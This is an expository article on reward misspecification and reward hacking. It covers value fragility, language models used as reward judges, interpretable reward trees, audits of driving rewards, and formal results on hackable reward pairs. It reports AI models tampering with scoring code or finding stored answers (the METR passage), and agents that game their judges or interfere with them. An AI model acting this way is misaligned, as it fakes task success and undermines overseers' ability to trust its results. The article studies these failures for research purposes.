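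A short proxy reward may have the same best policy as a true reward with a longer minimum description, even though the two functions can't be equal. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state model, a reward for the terminal goal alone ignored a small penalty and still led to exactly the right behaviour. The length of the true reward is therefore not enough to show that every short reward is bad. The thesis depends on the stronger claim that optimizing any short reward would lose most of what people value.

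### How much one mistake costs

That stronger claim rests largely on the fragility of value. Arbital gives an example in which an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. An AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce 0 percent of the possible value instead of 95 percent, if the missing 50 specified that somebody must be conscious to experience the happiness. *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 percent similar to their friend.

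Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes three minds that each lack part of what people value. A mind that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, would settle for the feelings. A mind that placed no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

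All three cases remove a whole category of value, chosen because losing it would be disastrous. They don't show that a typical small error is as bad, and the essay itself says, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". The phone number example is also a special case, because neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people, whereas moving a coastline on a map by a millimetre leaves the map almost as useful as before.

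In the news feed example, wrong weights lost half a percent of the possible utility, while leaving out one attribute with a floor of −100 was disastrous. Theorem 2 can therefore be read as one precise version of the fragility claim, but it covers only omissions, not errors in general. The harm also depends on how hard the agent optimizes. A robot that stopped when all four attributes in the feed reached 5 would have done no harm, even with an incomplete reward.

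### Whether human values could be short after all

Frankena's list describes what people seem to value, and some of that may be habit. A person who gets bored easily may wish they didn't, and few gamblers would want an AI to preserve the exact strength of their addiction. If "values" means what people would endorse after long reflection, much of the apparent complexity might disappear. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis conclusively without settling what makes something valuable. LessWrong's entry allows that only some values may be morally relevant, and that those may form a manageable set.

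People who start with different intuitions might also reach different conclusions after reflection. Someone who thinks ethics ought to be simple could discard boredom and loyalty to friends as quirks, while someone who distrusts simplification could keep both. The shorter set of values might then be right for the first person but not the second.

Theories that sound short may also be long when written out in full. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter, can be stated in a sentence, but a program that applied it would need to recognize pleasure in any physical system. It would have to determine, for example, whether a computer feels more pleasure when it stores a larger number in its reward register. It would also need rules for counting identical copies of a mind and for comparing infinite populations. Each rule makes the description longer, and the choice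 of rules can greatly change which futures the theory ranks as best.

If the right values might fit on a page, designers could reasonably try to find them and program them directly; otherwise, an AI has to learn them. But designers can't write down even a short specification until they know which one is right. One commenter on Arbital's entry argues that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of that goal. A reply points out that ordinary tasks pose the same difficulty, such as telling an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars.

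### Short instructions for a model that already knows people

Language models changed this debate because a short sentence can now draw on a large store of knowledge about people. Conditional description length expresses the difference:

K_L(R | M) = the length in bits of the shortest program in L that computes R when it can use M for free

The ordinary description length of a reward function R is at most its conditional length given a model M, which could be a language model, plus the length of M and a small overhead for joining the two programs. Consider the instruction "Score this feed by how good it is for its users, all things considered". It has 70 characters, so at 8 bits each, the reward it produces takes about 560 bits to describe given a language model as the judge. If the description must also include the judge, and we use the one from the corridor example, the total is at most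 about 112 billion bits. Human values can therefore have a long description on their own but a short one given a model that has already learned about them.

Matthew Barnett made an argument of this kind in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values, which might lie or stay silent about them, and a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and carried out instructions as people meant them. Barnett concluded that such models would soon provide a usable "human value function", about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

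On this view, the complexity of value shows only that designers have to let an AI learn values instead of writing them by hand. Supporters of the thesis had anticipated part of this. Barnett quotes another Arbital entry, which says that a function for inferring human values from evidence could plausibly be much shorter than the values themselves, but that as of 2017 every formal proposal for such a function had quickly failed.

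In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* objecting to people who cite the essay as proof that he expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that its point was about how much information an AI's own preferences would have to contain, not about what an AI could predict. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher whom Barnett quotes, had long held that directing a powerful AI at any chosen goal is much harder than choosing the goal.

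Barnett agreed that getting an AI to care about human values was a separate problem, and did not claim that GPT-4 had solved it. He complained that MIRI had once presented both problems as hard. He cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". A year later, Barnett said that he had worded the post carelessly, but he stood by its content. He restated his argument more clearly, saying that people around 2015 had expected AIs to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

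Writing a short instruction is not an achievement in itself, since a program that telephones a stranger and asks what is good would also be short. Defenders of Barnett's position can answer that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a model can read the full context and score millions of outputs. These abilities make the model much more useful as a reward, but scoring so many outputs also exposes it to far more attempts to find its mistakes.

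The conditional length also depends on M, so a comparison is fair only if M stays fixed. A better model shortens the descriptions of good and bad goals alike. Suppose, for illustration, that under some model "what users would approve of on reflection" takes 100 bits and "what gets users to press the approve button" takes 80. A learner that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit would give the button goal 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much weight. If a better model cuts both descriptions by 50 bits, that factor doesn't change. A designer who writes the instruction by hand can choose the longer one, but nobody writes by hand what a trained policy ends up pursuing, so the difference in length matters there.

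### Knowing what people want and being trained towards it

A language model that knows what people want can be used in training as the judge, which supplies the reward, or as the policy. The policy starts with that knowledge, but training then pushes it towards whatever the judge scores highly. Neither role guarantees that the model's knowledge will determine how the trained policy behaves.

A language model will classify sweeping dirt under a rug as a failure to clean. But if the designers of the office-cleaning robot use this model as the judge and show it only a photograph of the floor after each session, the robot still earns full reward for hiding the dirt. The judge's standard is correct, but the photograph doesn't show what is under the rug. Training will still reward hiding the dirt even if the robot's policy is itself a language model that can classify this as wrong.

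The judge can also meet Barnett's standard of agreement with ordinary human judgement on typical outcomes while overrating a few strange ones. A heavily optimized policy will produce more of these strange outcomes. Human raters have the same weakness, so matching them does not remove it. The judge must also run on a physical system, and a sufficiently capable agent might find it easier to interfere with that system than to earn the judge's approval honestly.

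Barnett's evidence is therefore strong against the claim that designers can't obtain a short, usable description of human values, but much weaker on how reliable such a description would be as a training target. The older thesis gives no reason to expect a language-model judge to fail because its instruction is short.

### A short reward can be complete and a long one incomplete

The number of attributes that a reward covers and its description length can vary independently. The news feed has examples of every combination, with lengths measured given whatever programs or models the designers already have:

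| Reward for the news feed | Length | Attributes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue alone | short | one of four |
| 500 weighted signals about clicks and viewing time | long | at most two of four |
| "How good it is for its users, all things considered", graded by a language model | short | all four, if the judge can assess them |
| A detailed formula for each of the four attributes | long | all four |

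If the 500 weights follow no pattern and each takes 32 bits, the second reward needs 16,000 bits for its weights alone, and it still leaves out community well-being. Under Theorem 2, that reward is as dangerous as the shortest one if the floor for well-being is low enough.

Omitting an attribute that the designers can already measure also shortens the reward very little. Given programs for the four attributes, `a+b+c+d` takes 7 characters and `a+b` takes 3, so ignoring half of what people care about saves 32 bits. Rounding long weights to two digits could save thousands of bits without dropping any attribute.

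The two arguments are easy to confuse because a designer writing a reward by hand often shortens it by leaving things out. In a 2017 talk that Barnett quotes, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other terms Mickey cared about. This is an argument about coverage, since a one-line instruction to a judge with knowledge of floods could have included those terms without listing them, provided the judge could observe the floor.

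## The case that readable rewards are safer

Some researchers expect every reward function to contain mistakes, whatever its length, and care most about whether people can find them. They consider a readable reward safer, though no more likely to be correct, because a person can see what it rewards, notice where that differs from what they want, and fix it. This argument can fail if the readable reward is too crude to train a good agent, or if a person reads it without seeing the flaw.

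### Learning a reward tree from preferences

Hand-written reward formulas are often readable, but somebody has to write them. Learning a neural reward model from people's preferences avoids that work but produces a model nobody can read. Bewley and Lecue (2021) tried a form in between, the decision tree, in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. Each branching point holds a yes-or-no test, such as whether a robot is within 1 metre of its goal, and each leaf (endpoint) holds a reward.

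A person compares pairs of recorded episodes and says which is better. Six hundred comparisons take about an hour. The algorithm scores each episode so that the differences between scores match the person's choices as closely as possible. It then divides each score evenly among the episode's steps. The reward at a leaf is the average score of the steps that fall into it.

Suppose a good ten-step episode scores 8 and a poor one scores 2, or 0.8 and 0.2 per step. If the good episode spends six steps near the goal and the poor one spends two, the leaf for "near the goal" gets (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.65. The other leaf covers the remaining twelve steps and gets (4 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 12 = 0.40.

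The tree starts as a single leaf. At each stage, the algorithm tries every available test at every leaf and adds the one that most reduces the variation within leaves. It then removes tests and keeps the version of the tree that best balances fitting the preferences with having few leaves. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) got better results by choosing the test that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree predicts wrongly.

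Each of these tests looks at one number, such as a distance, so the method does not suit images. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the yes-or-no tests with probabilities, which lets gradient descent train the whole tree at once. At each branching point, an input x goes left with probability

σ(β(x · w + b))

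Training sets the weights w and b, σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how sharp the test is. The reward is the average of all the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Every leaf contributes to that average, so nobody can trace a score to a few decisions. To make the score readable, Kalra and Brown use only the most probable leaf.

### What people found in the trees

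Bewley and Lecue collected preferences from 62 people for a task in which a simulated car drives to a randomly placed goal. The trained car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it. The top of the reward tree looked sensible, with the highest reward for being close to the goal, but lower branches penalized leaving a narrow corridor around the starting line and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car had always started facing right, so it drove straight ahead in most of the successful episodes. Because the algorithm divides credit evenly among steps, it rewards any behavior that successful episodes share, whether or not it helped.

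In another task, one person's feedback produced a tree that rewarded a lunar lander for being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed. Bewley and Lecue then spread the person's comparisons over more of the training. The new tree penalized falling too fast, and the landings became softer. Reading the first tree explained the crash, but the repair came from better-timed feedback rather than from editing the tree.

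Kalra and Brown learned a reward function in the form of a readable tree, so they could see a flaw in it before training an agent. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its track. They learned the tree from preferences over recordings of random behaviour, in which the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The tree had three tests, which depended mostly on the angle of the pole, and no clear limit on the cart's position. Agents trained on it scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting position but about 8 when they started near the end of the track. An agent trained on the true reward scored 172 from there, and a neural reward model trained on the same preferences led to a score of about 21, so the tree was no better aligned than the network.

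This was an easy case for reading the tree. Kalra and Brown already knew the true reward, and the reward had only two inputs, so a plot of the neural network's output would probably have shown the same gap. Their result on the video game Beam Rider is stronger evidence because the inputs were images. They compared the frames that went left and right at each branching point and saw that the tree gave no reward for a yellow flash, which marks a destroyed enemy ship but also appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. A neural reward model led to the same behaviour, but Kalra and Brown discovered this only after training.

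A tree also lets people trace a reward back to the data behind it. Bewley and colleagues examined a 17-leaf tree for a task in which one aircraft chases another. It contained the correct minimum altitude, but its smallest distance threshold was 43.3 when the ideal distance was 20, so someone repairing this reward would know to collect more comparisons at short distances. They traced one odd leaf to a single step in a single episode. They also found 49 comparisons between episodes in which the aircraft flew too low and episodes that had visited the neighbouring leaf, and the low-flying episode lost every time.

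Using a readable tree usually reduces performance somewhat. In the first three rows of the table, 0 is the result of a random policy and 100 is the result of training on the true reward. The next two rows give the percentage of the best possible return on a grid of handwritten digits, and the last two give game scores, using the better of two versions of each tree.

| Task | Neural reward model | Tree, most probable or only leaf | Tree, average over leaves |
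|---|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 100 | 88 | – |
| Chase an aircraft | 103 | 96 | – |
| Land | 99 | 95 | – |
| Digits 0 to 3 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.7 | 92.9 | 97.3 |
| Breakout | 48.9 | 16.6 | 29.3 |
| Beam Rider | 254.9 | 64.1 | 94.9 |

The loss was modest on the simpler tasks and large on the two video games. Kalra and Brown suspect that the single-leaf rewards were too sparse for the agent to learn from in the games. In the aircraft tasks, the preferences came from a program that applied the true reward. Wrong answers had little effect until they made up about 20 percent of the total, which suggests that the method could tolerate inconsistent answers from people.

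The tree format does not guarantee readability. A full tree of depth 12 has 4,096 leaves. Each input goes through only 12 tests, so each score has a short explanation, but nobody can survey all 4,096 leaves and say which ones an agent will seek out. Kalra and Brown found even a tree of depth 4 hard to interpret when its inputs were images of ten different digits.

### Weights on named features

A weighted sum of a few named features is easier to inspect than a large tree. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume, like Laidlaw and colleagues, that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Many possible true rewards meet this condition, so they train the policy to do well under whichever is worst for it. In one version, they consider only weighted sums of known features, with no negative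 weights. The worst case is then a short list of weights that a person can read to look for the policy's weak points.

For example, suppose a traffic controller's proxy is speed, and the other features are smoothness and the distance between cars. Under the base policy, the three features are uncorrelated, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.6, speed must have a weight of 0.6 in the true reward, and the squares of the other two weights must sum to 0.64. A new policy raises speed by 2, lowers distance by 2 and leaves smoothness unchanged. The worst case puts a weight of 0.8 on distance and none on smoothness, so the true reward changes by 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. The designer can see from the weights that this policy gains speed at the expense of distance.

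Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained this way had the best worst-case performance over the features in the proxy. Their advantage shrank when the evaluation used features from the true reward that the proxy lacked, such as commute time in a traffic simulation. A version of the method that did not assume named features lost very little. So a reader can use the list of weights to see which listed features are vulnerable, but may wrongly conclude that a policy is safe when the feature it damages is not on the list.

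Another approach keeps the neural reward model and adds a readable description. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to describe which features of an answer raise its score. To check a description, they added the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removed it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. On one reward model, 48 percent of their best explainer's descriptions passed both tests, compared with 36 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. They used the descriptions to build new training examples for the reward model, and report better resistance to reward hacking on benchmarks. This supports the idea of finding and repairing flaws, and doesn't require the reward itself to be readable. But about half of the descriptions failed at least one test, so a person who relied on them would often misunderstand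 the reward.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) is the kind of audit that readable rewards are supposed to make possible. It reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studies ten of them in detail. Of its eight checks, the first five identify faults and the last three give warnings.

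| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 clearly added hints, and none of the 8 studied in detail gave a safety guarantee |
| Does it rank trips as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it tolerate too much risk? | all 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager would cause |
| Did the agent learn a loophole? | no catastrophic cases, one milder one |
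| Does it omit something that matters? | all 10 did, in the auditors' judgement |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | a possible case is penalizing both collisions and repair costs |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | all 8 teams that described their process did |
| Is the published description complete? | 9 of 10 were incomplete |

A made-up reward shows how the second and third checks work. A car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 points for a collision. If it crashes halfway, it scores 5 − 3 = 2, which beats the 0 points for staying parked. Raising the penalty to 100 fixes this ranking, since the crash then scores −95. But a successful trip earns 10, so 9.5 successful trips offset one crash, and driving still outscores parking for any car that crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. Under the strictest of the nine published rewards,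 driving outscores parking until crashes are about 2,000 times as frequent as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Knox and colleagues argue that designers need not settle for a small penalty just because a large one can teach a car that has just started learning never to move. Designers can start with a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves.

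The audit depended on having the rewards written out. Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors to complete nine of the ten descriptions, and they could spot missing or duplicated components only by reading the formulas. But the comparison between crashing and parking requires only a score for each trip, so an auditor could also run it on a neural reward model.

The results also show that people can overlook serious flaws in a readable formula. The eight teams that described their process had each written a weighted sum and adjusted it by hand, so they had looked at their rewards many times. Knox and colleagues found the preference for crashing by adding up the points for whole trips.

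### Four numbers that experts misjudged

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how well people understand rewards they have written themselves. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few steps as possible. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

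The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and few formats could be more readable. Yet 16 of the 30 experts submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when they were as far apart as possible.

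One expert chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable, since the best state has the highest reward and the worst state the lowest. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking. Suppose the food is nine steps away and an agent that keeps drinking never becomes thirsty. An agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty then eats for ten steps on average before it has to return:

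| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat without being thirsty | 9 | 9 |
| Become thirsty while eating | 1 | −0.35 |
| Walk back thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 29 | 2.65 |

Drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7. Lowering the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from 0.3 to 0 doesn't solve the problem, because staying at the water then earns 0 and the trip earns −0.35. The penalty for being thirsty on the way back also has to change.

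The total reward is the reward for each state multiplied by the time the agent spends in it, summed over all states. The written reward function gives only the reward for each state. The time spent in each state depends on the distance to the food, how quickly thirst sets in, and the policy, so a reader has to solve a planning problem to know what behaviour the reward favours.

Booth and colleagues recorded what the experts said as they worked. Of the 30 experts, 83 percent talked about ranking how good each state was, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over time. Even an expert who warned that the agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for being hungry and not thirsty. That function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

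The experts also overfitted their rewards to particular learning algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them, or 68 percent, had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert replaced the values −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1 with −5, 15, 5 and 100. Under one algorithm, the score over all of training fell from about 138,000 to about 1,000. Divided by 100, the new values are close to the old ones, so a reader would have little reason to expect such a drop.

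The study covered one task and had no comparison group with less readable rewards, so it can't show whether readability reduced the number of mistakes. About half of the experts noticed an apparent error in their reward and revised it. Booth and colleagues found the remaining errors by computing the best policy for every placement of the food and water, which is easy in a small grid. On larger tasks, designers would have to train agents and watch what they do, which is the work that a readable reward was supposed to avoid.

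### When the agent can read the rule

A language model can read a formula, a test file or a rubric as easily as a person can, so a readable reward may also make its flaws easier for the agent to find. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported reward hacking by leading models, which tampered with scoring code or found stored answers. This behaviour was much more common on tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function. The tasks also differed in other ways, so visibility may be only part of the explanation.

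Agents can exploit rewards they cannot read, as the bicycle and boat-race agents did, because they try enough behaviours during training to find a flaw by accident. Reading the reward function shortens the search. If one random attempt in a million uses a loophole, an agent that cannot read the code needs about a million attempts to find it, while an agent that understands the code may need only one.

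Designers can show a rule to auditors and hide it from the agent, as with the hidden tests in *SpecBench*. But any flaws in the rule remain, and if the rule is used to reward millions of answers during training, the agent can still learn to exploit them from the scores alone. Designers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training, as long as they don't repeatedly select agents by their results on those tests.

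## The view that exploitability depends on the pair of rewards

The arguments so far are about the proxy reward's own properties, such as how many terms it has or how easily a person can read it. Skalse and colleagues instead define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Under their definition, whether an agent can hack a proxy depends on the true reward and on the policies available to the agent.

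### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Let J₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under a reward function R₁, and J₂(π) its average return under R₂. In a given environment, R₁ and R₂ are a hackable pair for a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

An agent that switches from π to π′ then gains under R₁ and loses under R₂. If no two policies in the set meet this condition, the pair of rewards is unhackable. Only a strict reversal counts, so a pair can be unhackable even if some policies tie under one reward and differ under the other.

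Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank every policy in the set identically, like the corridor's goal reward and its shaped version. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so it never contradicts another reward, but an agent can't learn anything from it. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

The paper also defines a stricter relation, order-preserving simplification (which it calls just "simplification"). R₂ simplifies R₁ in this sense if it never reverses R₁'s ranking of two policies, never separates two policies that tie under R₁, and creates at least one new tie.

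### A robot with three rooms to clean

The paper's main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a set of rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the return is the total value of the cleaned rooms. The table gives the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | no | a higher proxy score never means a lower true value |
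| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | yes | the attic alone scores 1 and the other two rooms score 0, but their true values are 1 and 2 |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | no | cleaning more rooms is always worth more |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | yes | attic and bedroom score 2 and the kitchen scores 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3 |

In the first row, a list with a higher proxy score includes at least one more room out of the attic and bedroom. Leaving out the kitchen lowers the true value by at most 1, so the total can't be lower. In the third row, the two least valuable rooms are together worth 2.5, more than the kitchen. The proxy (1, 1, 1) becomes hackable once the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

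Dropping a term or rounding a weight is therefore only sometimes safe, and the number of remaining terms is a poor guide to when. Suppose a house has 100 rooms of equal value. A proxy that leaves out one room is unhackable, for the same reason as in the first row. A proxy that leaves out two is hackable, because cleaning one listed room scores higher under the proxy than cleaning both unlisted rooms, though it is worth less. So a proxy with 98 of 100 terms can be hackable when a proxy with two of three terms is not.

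Exploitability also depends on which term the designer drops. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 4 for the kitchen, the designer can safely leave out the attic but not the kitchen. Without the kitchen term, the attic and bedroom together score 3 and the kitchen scores 0, though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that omitted details are harmless if, taken together, they matter less than any detail that remains. This can fail when the remaining values are close. Suppose the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 1.6 for the kitchen. The attic is worth less than either of the other rooms, but a proxy that ignores it gives the kitchen 1.6 and the attic and bedroom together 1.5. By choosing the kitchen over the other two rooms, the robot gains 0.1 on the proxy but loses 0.9 in true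 value. The paper gives no simpler general test for this robot than checking whether the proxy reverses the ranking of any two sets of rooms.

Two changes that are each safe can be unsafe when combined. A designer could round (1, 1.5, 2) to (1, 1, 1), then drop the kitchen to get (1, 1, 0). Each step gives an unhackable pair, but the final proxy gives the attic a higher reward than the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth twice as much under the original reward. The attic and kitchen tied after the first step, and the second step broke that tie in the attic's favour. Order-preserving simplifications never split ties, so a designer can safely apply one after another. The rounding step qualifies because the eight lists have eight different true values, which leaves no ties to split.

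### Why randomness makes almost every pair hackable

Those eight policies are deterministic, meaning the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. The pair (1, 1.5, 2) and (1, 1, 1), which was safe before, then becomes hackable. One policy always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 40 percent of the time, for a proxy score of 1.4 and a true value of 1.6. Another cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true value.

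Randomness can also spoil a simplification that looks safe on a graph. In another example from the paper, the true reward is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is highest at the best position and falls away on both sides. The proxy is a step function that pays a fixed amount near the best position and nothing elsewhere. An agent at position B can stay there, or move to A or C with equal probability and remain there. The paper gives no numbers, but the following values fit the shapes:

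| Reward | A | B | C | Stay at B | Half chance each of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Step function | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gamble is better under the Gaussian and worse under the step function. If the agent had to take a fixed action in each of these three positions, the two rewards would never reverse a ranking.

Theorem 1 generalizes this by showing that if a set of policies contains an open set, the two rewards in any unhackable pair are equivalent or at least one is trivial. A set is open if slightly changing the action probabilities of any policy in it, in any direction, gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies contains an open set.

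The reason is that returns are linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) · F(s, a)

For the cleaning robot, the visit counts reduce to the probabilities of cleaning each room. A given change in these probabilities changes the return by the same amount regardless of the original policy. Policies with equal returns therefore lie on a flat surface, whose orientation depends on the reward function.

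If the surfaces for two rewards have different tilts, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. This happens even when the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and the proxy is (1, 1.5, 1.99). Raising the attic's probability by 0.399 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 raises the proxy by 0.001 and lowers the true reward by 0.001. Ruling out every such change requires the surfaces to coincide and both rewards to increase toward the same side.

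This result extends from a small neighbourhood to the whole set because expected reward is linear in visit counts. If two distant policies tie under R₁, we can scale down the difference in their visit counts to find two policies in the neighbourhood that also tie under R₁. These two also tie under R₂, because the surfaces coincide there, and by linearity the distant pair does too. The two rewards therefore have the same ties, and since they never reverse a ranking, they are equivalent.

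A shorter proof works for agents that can flip a coin at the start and remember the result. If two nontrivial rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, the agent can match the return of any other policy by choosing between these two at random with the right probability. Suppose a policy is as good under R₁ as a 30 percent chance of the best policy and a 70 percent chance of the worst, but under R₂ it is as good as a 50 percent chance of each. Then a 40 percent chance of the best policy, with the worst otherwise, is better than that policy under R₁ and worse under R₂, so the pair is hackable. If the pair is unhackable, the chance of the best policy must therefore be the same under both rewards for every policy, which makes the rewards equivalent.

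The theorem still applies when we consider only policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem differently, by comparing the directions in which a small change of policy improves each return. The same argument covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, where returns are not linear in the model.

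### What is possible with finitely many policies

Theorem 1 does not cover finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. The ten-cell corridor has three moves in each cell, so it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies. Theorem 2 states that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, some nontrivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

The proof gradually changes the true reward R₁ into −R₁, which reverses every ranking, without passing through a trivial reward. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse. The proxy is the reward at the first new tie. This proves only that a safe proxy exists. The proxy may be no shorter or easier to measure than the true reward, and finding it this way requires knowing the true reward.

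As first published, the theorem required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose a robot can clean only an attic, and must choose between doing so never, half the time or always. Under any reward, more cleaning is better, worse or no different. Every proxy is therefore equivalent to the true reward, equivalent to its reverse, or trivial. The proof fails here because the value of cleaning the attic can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, which makes the reward trivial. Any set of just two policies has the same problem. The paper calls the correction minor, since larger sets of policies easily meet the extra condition.

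Theorem 3 says when a nontrivial order-preserving simplification exists. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and t the number of independent directions in which tied policies differ from each other. A simplification exists exactly when

t ≤ d − 2

The ranking depends on d numbers, one for each direction, and each independent tie removes one of them. If only one number is left, a designer can change the reward's scale or reverse its sign, but can't create a new tie without making everything tie.

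For the cleaning robot with one value per room, d is 3. The reward (1, 1.5, 2) has no ties, so t is 0 and a simplification exists. Under (1, 1, 1), the attic, bedroom and kitchen all tie, so t is 2 and no simplification exists. Any proxy that keeps those ties must give all three rooms the same value.

Skalse and colleagues also worked through every ranking in an environment with two states, 0 and 1. In each state, the agent chooses which state to be in next. It starts in either with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and alternate. Four policies can be ranked without ties in 24 ways, but only 12 of these come from any reward function, because the returns always satisfy

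J(always 0) + J(always 1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(alternate)

No reward function can therefore rank both "always 0" and "always 1" above both of the other policies.

Suppose the true ranking, from worst to best, is "always 0", "stay", "always 1", "alternate". A proxy can tie the two worst policies, for example by giving a reward of 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. The four returns are then 1, 1, 3 and 5. But no proxy can tie "stay" with "always 1" and keep the rest of the order. If those two had the same return, then by the equation the return of "always 0" would be halfway between that return and the return of "alternate", so "always 0" could not be worst while "alternate" was best.

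Here d is 2, so a ranking without ties can gain one tie but not a second. The paper defines the dimension of the policy set by counting linearly independent visit-count vectors, which gives 3 and would wrongly allow a second tie. Counting the directions in which the vectors differ matches the paper's results for this example.

### Why the proxy alone cannot settle the question

No measure computed from the proxy alone can determine whether it is hackable, because that also depends on the true reward. With deterministic policies, the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable if the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2) and hackable if it is (1, 1.5, 3), but its number of terms, description length and readability are the same in both cases. Every nontrivial proxy is likewise unhackable if the true reward is identical to it and hackable if the true reward is its negative. Capacity can't distinguish these cases either,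 because it doesn't depend on the true reward.

A reward that is zero everywhere is useless, but it is about as simple as a reward can be, and no true reward forms a hackable pair with it. A proxy with thousands of terms, however, is hackable over all stochastic policies if a small error in one weight changes its ranking of policies.

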